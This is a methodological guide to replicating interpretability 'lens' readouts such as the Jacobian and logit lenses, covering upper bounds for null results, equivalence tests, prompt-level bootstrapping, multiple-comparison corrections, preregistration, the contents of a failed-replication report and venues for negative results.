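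If a model fails the task, there is nothing for the lens to find. The course notes from Northeastern University suggest testing models on puns such as "I used to be a banker, but I lost", and warn that a small model may never predict "interest", even after several example puns. A model that answers correctly may still have memorised the answer without using the intermediate step. It helps to ask for that step separately, for example with "Which animal spins webs?"

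Even when the metric matches the claim, two tools may include different tokens in their rankings. *Jacobian Lens Playground*, an online tool, leaves out control markers and whitespace-only tokens. If a concept ranks 12th in the full list and five of the tokens above it are of these kinds, it would rank 7th in the tool's list, and a miss at pass@10 would become a hit.

The fifth explanation limits what a null result on a new model can show. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (*Surrogate Fidelity*, 2026) compared eleven models on yes-or-no questions. They deleted one sentence at a time from each prompt and measured how far the model's preference for "yes" moved. For the median pair of models, one model's preferences explained 72% of the variation in the other's, but its deletion effects explained only 45% of the variation in the other's deletion effects. The gap narrowed when they separated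 questions by their correct answer, so part of the 72% reflects agreement on easy answers. Still, models that give the same answers may rely on different parts of the text. A null result on a new model is therefore a reason to narrow the original claim, but only weak evidence that the original result was wrong.

### An invented example: 0 of 60 prompts

In a hypothetical example, a paper reports that a lens ranks the intermediate concept in its top 10 on 40% of prompts. Another team tests the lens on 60 new questions, all of which the model answers correctly, and the concept never reaches the top 10.

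If the true rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent, the probability of no recoveries is $(1-p)^{60}$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same answer. A true rate of 40% would produce no recoveries in about one of every 20 trillion replications, so the result contradicts the paper. The published rate is also uncertain, but even if it came from only 50 prompts, its 95% interval would be about 28% to 54%, far above 4.9%.

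Now suppose the paper had reported 3% instead of 40%. A lens with that rate would miss all 60 prompts 16% of the time, so the null result would not contradict the claim. The same result is evidence against the 40% claim because the test would almost certainly have detected an effect that large.

The number of usable prompts determines which case applies:

| Usable prompts, no recoveries | Upper bound on the rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 3% |
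|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 83% |
| 20 | 14% | 54% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 16% |
| 99 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.01% |

If the model had answered only six of the 60 questions correctly, the bound would barely fall below the published 40%. The value of $k$ also matters. At $k$ = 1,000, a count of zero would suggest a scoring error, because even random token orderings would recover some concepts.

### Equivalence tests

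Many replications compare two lenses. An equivalence test can show that they perform equally, but a difference that is not statistically significant does not. The researcher fixes a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside it.

Suppose that on $n$ prompts, only the Jacobian lens recovers the concept on $b$ of them and only the logit lens on $c$. The difference in pass@k and its approximate 90% interval are

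$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad d \pm 1.645 \times \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The interval is 90% because the procedure makes two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each end. The table gives four invented outcomes with a margin of 10 percentage points:

| $n$ | $b$ | $c$ | Difference (points) | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8 | 5 | 5.0 | −4.8 to 14.8 | Undecided |
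| 300 | 20 | 17 | 1.0 | −2.3 to 4.3 | No difference that matters |
| 300 | 14 | 3 | 3.7 | 1.4 to 5.9 | A difference, but too small to matter |
| 300 | 75 | 21 | 18.0 | 12.9 to 23.1 | A difference that matters |

An ordinary significance test would find no difference in either of the first two rows, but only the second row supports a claim of equivalence. A result contradicts the claim that one lens is better if just the upper end of its interval is below the margin. Similarly, 0 recoveries in 60 prompts shows that the recovery rate is below 5%, but showing that it is below 2% would require 149 prompts without a recovery.

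Researchers have to choose the equivalence margin before they see the data. In the first row, someone who chose 15 points afterwards could declare the lenses equivalent. A sensible margin is the smallest advantage that would justify the effort of fitting a Jacobian lens, since the logit lens needs no fitting.

### Layers are not separate experiments

Reading 11 layers on 60 prompts gives 660 ranks but far fewer independent results, because every layer processes the same prompts and each layer's residual stream contains most of the previous layer's. With two equally good lenses and 11 independent layers, a given lens would do worse at all 11 with probability 1 in 2,048. If every layer always gave the same result, that probability would be 1 in 2.

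When $m$ readouts from the same prompt have an average correlation of $\rho$, $N$ readouts are worth about as much as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 660 readouts, 11 layers and a correlation of 0.8, this is 73, barely more than the number of prompts.

A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts accounts for this without an estimate of $\rho$:

1. Draw 60 prompts at random with replacement, and keep all layers, positions and lenses for each.
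2. Recompute the complete score, including the choice of the best layer.
3. Repeat 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval.

Chlenski and colleagues had 27,516 text segments from 3,270 prompts, and they resampled the prompts, not the segments. When several prompts state the same fact, the fact is the unit to resample. If the 60 invented prompts stated 12 facts in five wordings each, and all wordings of a fact succeeded or failed together, the upper bound would rise from 4.9% to 22%. The bootstrap cannot replace the formula in that example, because every resample of 60 misses contains only misses and the interval would run from 0 to 0.

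This interval reflects the choice of test prompts but not the choice of fitting text. Measuring the effect of the fitting text requires refitting the lens on different selections of it. Refitting can take little compute for a Jacobian lens, which is an average of per-prompt matrices. A researcher who saves these matrices can average a new selection of them without further backward passes. For the DeepSeek lens, saving them would take about 0.4 gigabytes per prompt, or 16 gigabytes in all.

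Resampling also shows how much agreement to expect from a replication. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) reran a standard circuit-finding method on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. Pairs of circuits from the same model had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56 across three small models and three tasks. A replicated circuit with a similarity of 0.5 to the published one may therefore match it about as closely as the method's own reruns match each other. The researchers tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. These numbers apply to circuits, but the same comparison would help with selected neurons or SAE features.

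### Searching for success, before and after a failure

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it pictures of people, and their analysis, which did not correct for multiple tests, found brain regions that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on BERT with random weights. The test used 300 sentences from film reviews and checked every combination of layer and principal component for a correlation with sentiment. Some combinations passed the usual 5% threshold, though the network had learned nothing. According to the paper, a correction for multiple tests should remove them.

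A lens study can make hundreds of comparisons without anyone counting them. With 25 layers, four positions and three values of $k$, there are 300 combinations, and about 15 would pass a test at the 5% level even if there were nothing for the lens to find. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested whether a number mentioned earlier pulls a language model's estimates toward it, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative depending on the combination. By choosing among them, a researcher could even report a consistent effect in three models.

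One correction is to repeat the entire search with the concepts shuffled among the prompts and record the best score each time. If $B$ shuffles produce $x$ best scores at least as high as the real one, then

$$p\text{-value} = \frac{x + 1}{B + 1}$$

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 shuffles can be enough, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or 0.048. Shuffling only requires rescoring the existing readouts. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls on statisticians to develop dedicated testing methods for searches over thousands of neurons.

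Attempts to rescue a failed replication can produce a false success, because the researcher refits the lens, changes the layers or filters the matrix until the effect appears. Five independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of a false success, produce at least one 23% of the time. Researchers seldom search as hard for errors after a success, so the bias mostly favors positive results. One rescue attempt on GPT-2 seemed to work only because the lens returned filler tokens. A successful rescue is a new hypothesis that needs testing on prompts that played no part in finding it.

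Someone who expects a failure can also try settings until the lens fails. Reporting the best setting, as Da Silva and colleagues did for DoLa, avoids this and makes a negative result stronger.

### Preregistering a replication

Preregistration means publishing a time-stamped plan before collecting the data. In *Preregistering NLP Research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) proposed lists of questions for different kinds of natural language processing (NLP) study. They also favour registered reports, in which reviewers judge the plan before there are any results. Vaccaro's template covers behavioural experiments with AI agents, but the same concern applies to lenses, where researchers can easily do another run and leave it out of the paper.

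For a lens replication, a short plan could look like this (also invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On two-step questions, the Jacobian lens recovers the intermediate concept more often than the logit lens does |
| Metric | Pass@10 at the last prompt token, over the middle half of the layers, with the full vocabulary |
| Margin | 10 percentage points |
| Exclusions | Questions the model answers wrongly; concepts longer than one token |
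| Stopping rule | Analyse once, after 300 usable questions |

The exclusions must depend on the model's answers and never on the lens readouts. The stopping rule matters because every test is another chance of a false positive. A researcher who tests for a difference after each batch of 60 questions, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of a false positive by the fifth test, instead of the 5% chance with a single test.

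Vaccaro also proposes that researchers disclose their pilot work, such as how many prompts they tried and on which models. The template lets researchers adapt their plan if they write the rule for doing so in advance. In a lens study, they might specify that they will switch to a named set of easier questions if the model answers fewer than half of the pilot questions correctly.

Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that preregistration helps when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes an undisclosed search easy, and that publishing the code doesn't solve this because it reproduces only the analysis the researcher kept. Both replies are convincing for lens studies. But when the lenses and prompts are already public, the researcher may have seen the readouts before registering, so a time stamp is weak protection and writing the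 test questions after registration is safer.

### The case against strict plans

Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, set out the objections to preregistration as a dialogue. One objection is that much research starts from curiosity about a model rather than a hypothesis. Their example is a study of multilingual BERT that found knowledge transferred best between languages with similar structure. The researchers could hardly have listed in advance which properties of the languages would matter. Another objection is that if reviewers came to trust registered studies more, supervisors might steer students away from exploratory work.

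Holding researchers to their first hypothesis can even encourage selective reporting. In another of their examples, two researchers expect the same technique to perform best. One finds that a rival technique works better and publishes that result. The other keeps adding datasets until the expected technique scores higher. Søgaard and colleagues conclude that a plan must allow its author to relabel a study as exploratory.

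Lens research has benefited from this freedom. Nanda and colleagues, for example, found Chinese tokens in Qwen's readouts of puns, which no plan could have specified in advance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demands statistical rigour but exempts work meant to generate hypotheses.

These objections apply much less to registering a replication, because the original paper already supplies the claim and usually the metric. The plan also doesn't have to fix every setting. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests registering the method for choosing settings instead of the settings themselves, so a plan could list which refits the team will try if the first lens fails. Finding out why a lens failed is exploratory and doesn't need a plan, as long as the team leaves some prompts unread so it can test any explanation it finds on them.

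## What should the report of a failed replication contain?

When a readout fails to replicate, the fault may lie in the claim, the model or the code. Readers can judge which only if the team records what it ran in enough detail for someone else to run it again.

### What to record

A report should begin by quoting the original claim with its scope (the model, kind of prompt, layers and metric). It should then give a table of every deviation from the original and whether each could explain the null result.

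The report should give the exact revision of both the model and the tokenizer, because developers can change the files behind a model's name. It should name the library versions and the hook point, which is the place in each block where the code reads the residual stream. It should also state the numerical precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Tokens with slightly different logits can therefore tie, and their ranks then depend on how the code breaks ties. For the fit, the report should list the documents used, their order and the random seeds.

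The report should include a public file with the fitted lens or probe and the raw ranks. The ranks can go in a table with one row per prompt and layer, which needs only the target token, its rank and the top token. Readers can then recompute pass@k for another $k$, leave out a doubtful prompt or look for filler tokens, which they can't do from an average.

The report should also list the controls that failed and the configurations the team abandoned, and state in a sentence what the result does not show.

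### A specimen for the 0-of-60 replication

This sample report fills in the details of the earlier example, in which a lens did not rank the intermediate concept in its top 10 on any of 60 new questions. All names and numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original claim | "On two-step questions, the lens ranks the intermediate concept in its top 10 on 40% of prompts" (20 of 50; Model M; last prompt token; any layer) |
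| Result | 0 of 60 new questions, all answered correctly by Model M; one-sided 95% upper bound 4.9% |
| Conclusion | Contradicts the claim for two-step questions in general on Model M |
| Model and tokenizer | Model M, 32 blocks, revision 4e1c09a for both; beginning-of-text token added |
| Software | Python 3.11, PyTorch 2.5.1, transformers 5.13.0; 32-bit precision |
| Hook point | Output of each block, before the final normalisation |
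| Fit | 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from Corpus C; document list attached; seed 0 |
| Files | Lens; prompts; code; 1,920 ranks (60 prompts × 32 layers) |
| Controls passed | Last layer matches the model's logits; 19 of the 50 original prompts recovered; concept ranks first at the last layer on 20 prompts where it is the model's next word |
| Controls failed | Lenses fitted on separate halves of the corpus disagree in blocks 0 to 5 |
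| All configurations | Seeds 0, 1 and 2, each selecting different text, and one fit without the first four positions: 0, 0, 1 and 0 of 60 |
| Plan | Registered before the team wrote the questions; seed 0 named as the main run |
| AI use | An AI agent wrote the scoring script; a team member read it and recomputed ten ranks by hand |
| Contact | The original authors saw the draft and confirmed the hook point |
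| Not shown | Whether Model M represents or uses the concept; what happens on other models; why the two sets of questions differ |

| Deviation | Original | Replication | Could it explain the null result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 by the original authors | 60 new ones | Yes |
| Fitting text | Private corpus | Public corpus | Unlikely, since 19 of the 50 original prompts worked |
| Precision | bfloat16 | 32-bit | Unlikely, for the same reason |
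| Code | Original authors' code | New implementation | Unlikely, for the same reason |

The most useful entry is the control on the original prompts, where the new lens and code found concepts in 19 of 50 cases. Because they work there, the difference probably comes from the questions. Without that control, a badly fitted lens could have explained the 0 of 60. The failed control concerns only the earliest blocks, but readers need it because the claim covers any layer.

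### Lens files, code and prompts

The original repository, *jacobian-lens*, is on Anthropic's GitHub account. It contains the reference code and two folders of prompts, one for replicating the paper's experiments and one for evaluating lenses. Anthropic wrote the prompts and released them with the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits reuse. The repository contains no model weights or text corpora, so a replication report has to document those separately. The report also has to identify the exact version of the code, as Davide and Collovà do by citing version 0.1.0 and commit 581d398.

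Published lens files differ in how much they record. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection for eight models, stores in each file a record of the model, target layer, number of skipped positions, number of prompts, dataset, code commit and full configuration. This record allowed *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* to match the fitting settings of the Qwen3.5-4B file before testing new code against it. Its developer also had to consult Anthropic's code to learn that the code reads the output of each block. The Olmo card now lists such conventions in a separate section.

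The eight-model collection also discloses a search without reporting all its results. For two models, the card says that the released R-lens was the best of several variants, but it gives no scores for the others.

Other collections record less. The listed metadata fields for the Llama lens in *jspace-lenses* include the number of prompts and the creation date, but not the corpus name. One collection of ready-made lenses, also called *jacobian-lens*, names only the library used to fit them. Another with the same name includes its fitting script, which shows that the developer used bfloat16 and 100 WikiText prompts. But the script loads the model by name without specifying a revision, so running it later could produce a lens for different weights.

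The file format also matters because some formats can run code on the reader's computer. The loading instructions for the eight-model collection turn off a PyTorch safeguard against this, while the *jspace-lenses* instructions leave it on. Safetensors avoids the problem because it stores only arrays and text metadata. The release also needs a licence. According to the card for the DeepSeek lens in another *jspace-lenses* collection, the matrices inherit the model's licence because they derive from its weights.

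### Results that weaken the paper's own claims

Davide and Collovà's paper on Minerva-7B has a section called "What we could not establish", separate from its limitations. They say each item is a measurement, not a caveat. In one item, they report that their automatic check, which searched the model's answers for the correct name, counted some answers as corrected when they had already been right, were still wrong or had become worse. They therefore used human judgements for their main result and kept the check only as a first filter.

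They also disclose that they replaced one of the two annotators, a language model, with a person after the model never used two of the five labels in 50 judgements. They report agreement before and after the change, but the new figure for the five-label scale needs correcting, because the paper gives it as 0.54 in one paragraph and 0.45 in the next (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The paper concludes that behavioural tests are "systematically blind to the internal states of aligned models", but its limitations section restricts the results to one checkpoint of one model. Many readers see only the abstract and conclusion, so the restriction belongs in the same sentence as the claim.

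### Wording the conclusion

The right wording depends on what the team kept the same and whether its controls passed:

| Wording | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not reproduced | The same model, data and method gave different numbers | "The published code recovered 12 of the 50 original prompts, not 20." |
| Not replicated on this model | The effect was absent on a new model, though the code passed its controls | "On Model N, the lens recovered 0 of 60 concepts." |
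| Contradicted | The test lies within the claim's stated scope, the controls passed and the interval excludes the published result | "On new two-step questions, Model M's rate is below 5%, not 40%." |

"Not reproduced" applies whether the original team published a wrong number or the second team ran the code incorrectly. "Contradicted" applies only when the original claim covers the new test. If the invented paper had reported only a rate for its own 50 prompts, results on the 60 new questions could not contradict it. A replication is inconclusive when a positive control fails or the interval is too wide to exclude the published result.

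Existing reports tend to overstate their conclusions. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* concludes that the Jacobian lens "does not work", when it could have stated: "On GPT-2 small and medium, the Jacobian lens predicted the next token worse than the logit lens did at nearly every layer; we did not test intermediate concepts." *JLence* describes selectivity as "NOT reproduced through 9B (a large-model effect)". The words in brackets present an untested explanation as a finding. But *JLence* prints the command for each experiment, so readers can see that the lens in its Gemma ablation was fitted on very little text.

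A forum post on the resources needed to run the lens, *anthropic s j lens a research engineer s analysis*, is a better example. In its opening note, the author limits the claims about quality to one small model, one metric and, in places, samples of 32, and makes no claim about whether the J-space is a workspace.

### Contacting the authors and correcting the report

The original authors can often clear up in one email details that a replication team would otherwise have to guess. For example, Hewitt and Liang's paper gives two sizes for the same hidden layer, and Gurnee and colleagues describe one ablation in two ways. The authors may also notice an error in the new code. It helps to send them the draft, the raw ranks and a short list of specific questions, with a date by which the team plans to publish. They should have a chance to reply, but they shouldn't be able to block publication.

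The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* from ECIR, an information retrieval conference, asks researchers to describe the communication they needed to gather all the information. This description shows how much of a method someone could recover from the paper alone. Direct contact is especially useful for the Jacobian lens, because Anthropic doesn't maintain the lens's repository or accept contributions to it.

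If the team later finds a mistake, it should add a dated notice at the top of the first report, and the first and corrected versions should link to each other. Suppose the invented team had used the wrong token for nine of its 60 concepts, and the corrected count is 7, or 12%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 22%. The notice should give both counts and explain that the conclusion has changed from "no concepts recovered" to "fewer than published". The first version should stay available so that anyone who cited it can see what changed. For code, NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* recommends the Software Heritage archive, which gives each version a permanent identifier.

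### Code written by AI agents

AI-written code can fail in a way that looks like a null result. If a scoring script catches every error and records a miss, 60 failed token lookups become 0 of 60. The author of the GPT-2 post, who is neither an AI researcher nor a developer, discloses that AI helped write all the code. The post's numerical checks support the lens calculation but do not cover the scoring. Before publishing, a person should:

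1. Read the code that selects tokens, positions and layers, and the code that handles errors.
2. Recompute the ranks for a few prompts by hand from the saved activations.
3. Break the code on purpose, for example by removing the normalisation, and confirm that a control fails.
4. Compare every number in the text with the output files.
5. Compare the list of configurations with the run logs, since an agent may have rerun an experiment without mentioning it.

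The fourth check would have caught an error in the GPT-2 post, which gives the size of the medium model as both 255 and 355 million parameters.

Disclosure helps readers decide where to look for errors and how much weight to give agreement between replications. Two teams whose code came from the same AI model may share a mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independently written implementations.

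Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* instructs coding agents on how to reproduce papers from a major machine learning conference. The agents must keep one page per claim, record every command with its output and publish their working files. They must label any reduced-scale test a "toy" and explain why they could not run the full one. These are good rules for record-keeping, but no mandatory step requires a person to check the result. The guide also lets agents substitute a similar open model if the original is not part of the paper's contribution. Claims about readouts usually concern a particular model, so testing them on a substitute is a replication rather than a reproduction.

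### Where to publish

Three established venues for negative results are active in 2026. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP meets in Budapest between 22 and 29 October, alongside the language-processing conference EMNLP. Submissions were limited to four pages and closed in June. The workshop's suitable topics include unstable published results and simple baselines that work suspiciously well. This year the organisers are asking everyone with an accepted paper to name the work that reported the original positive result, so that the organisers can arrange joint discussions.

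Blaas, DCosta and colleagues (2026) organised *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* at the machine learning conference ICLR on 27 April. They invited negative results on developing, aligning and evaluating large language models.

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, now an official track of NeurIPS, accepts failures to reproduce as well as confirmations. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) must accept the paper first, and the deadline for its decision was 30 September for this year's track. NeurIPS limits the track to claims from leading machine learning conferences and journals since 2025. A replication of the Jacobian lens may not qualify because Anthropic published the original on its own site. TMLR remains an option outside the track because it takes submissions throughout the year.

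Forums and model cards have no deadline or formal review, but readers can still improve the work. In the GPT-2 post, for example, the test of token frequency came from another user's comment. A team can publish there first and submit a paper later, after checking the venue's rules on prior publication.

It is unclear how many negative results in machine learning go unpublished. The organisers of the Insights workshop write that publishing them is difficult in most fields and harder in language processing because of its focus on benchmark improvements. The call for papers *ICLR 2026 Workshop* (Williams, 2025) also describes them as difficult to publish, but neither source gives a figure. The Insights proceedings contain 118 papers from 2020 to 2025, between 15 and 26 a year, but this count does not include failed experiments that nobody wrote up. Estimating the unpublished share would require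 a list of studies compiled before their results were known, such as a registry of planned replications.
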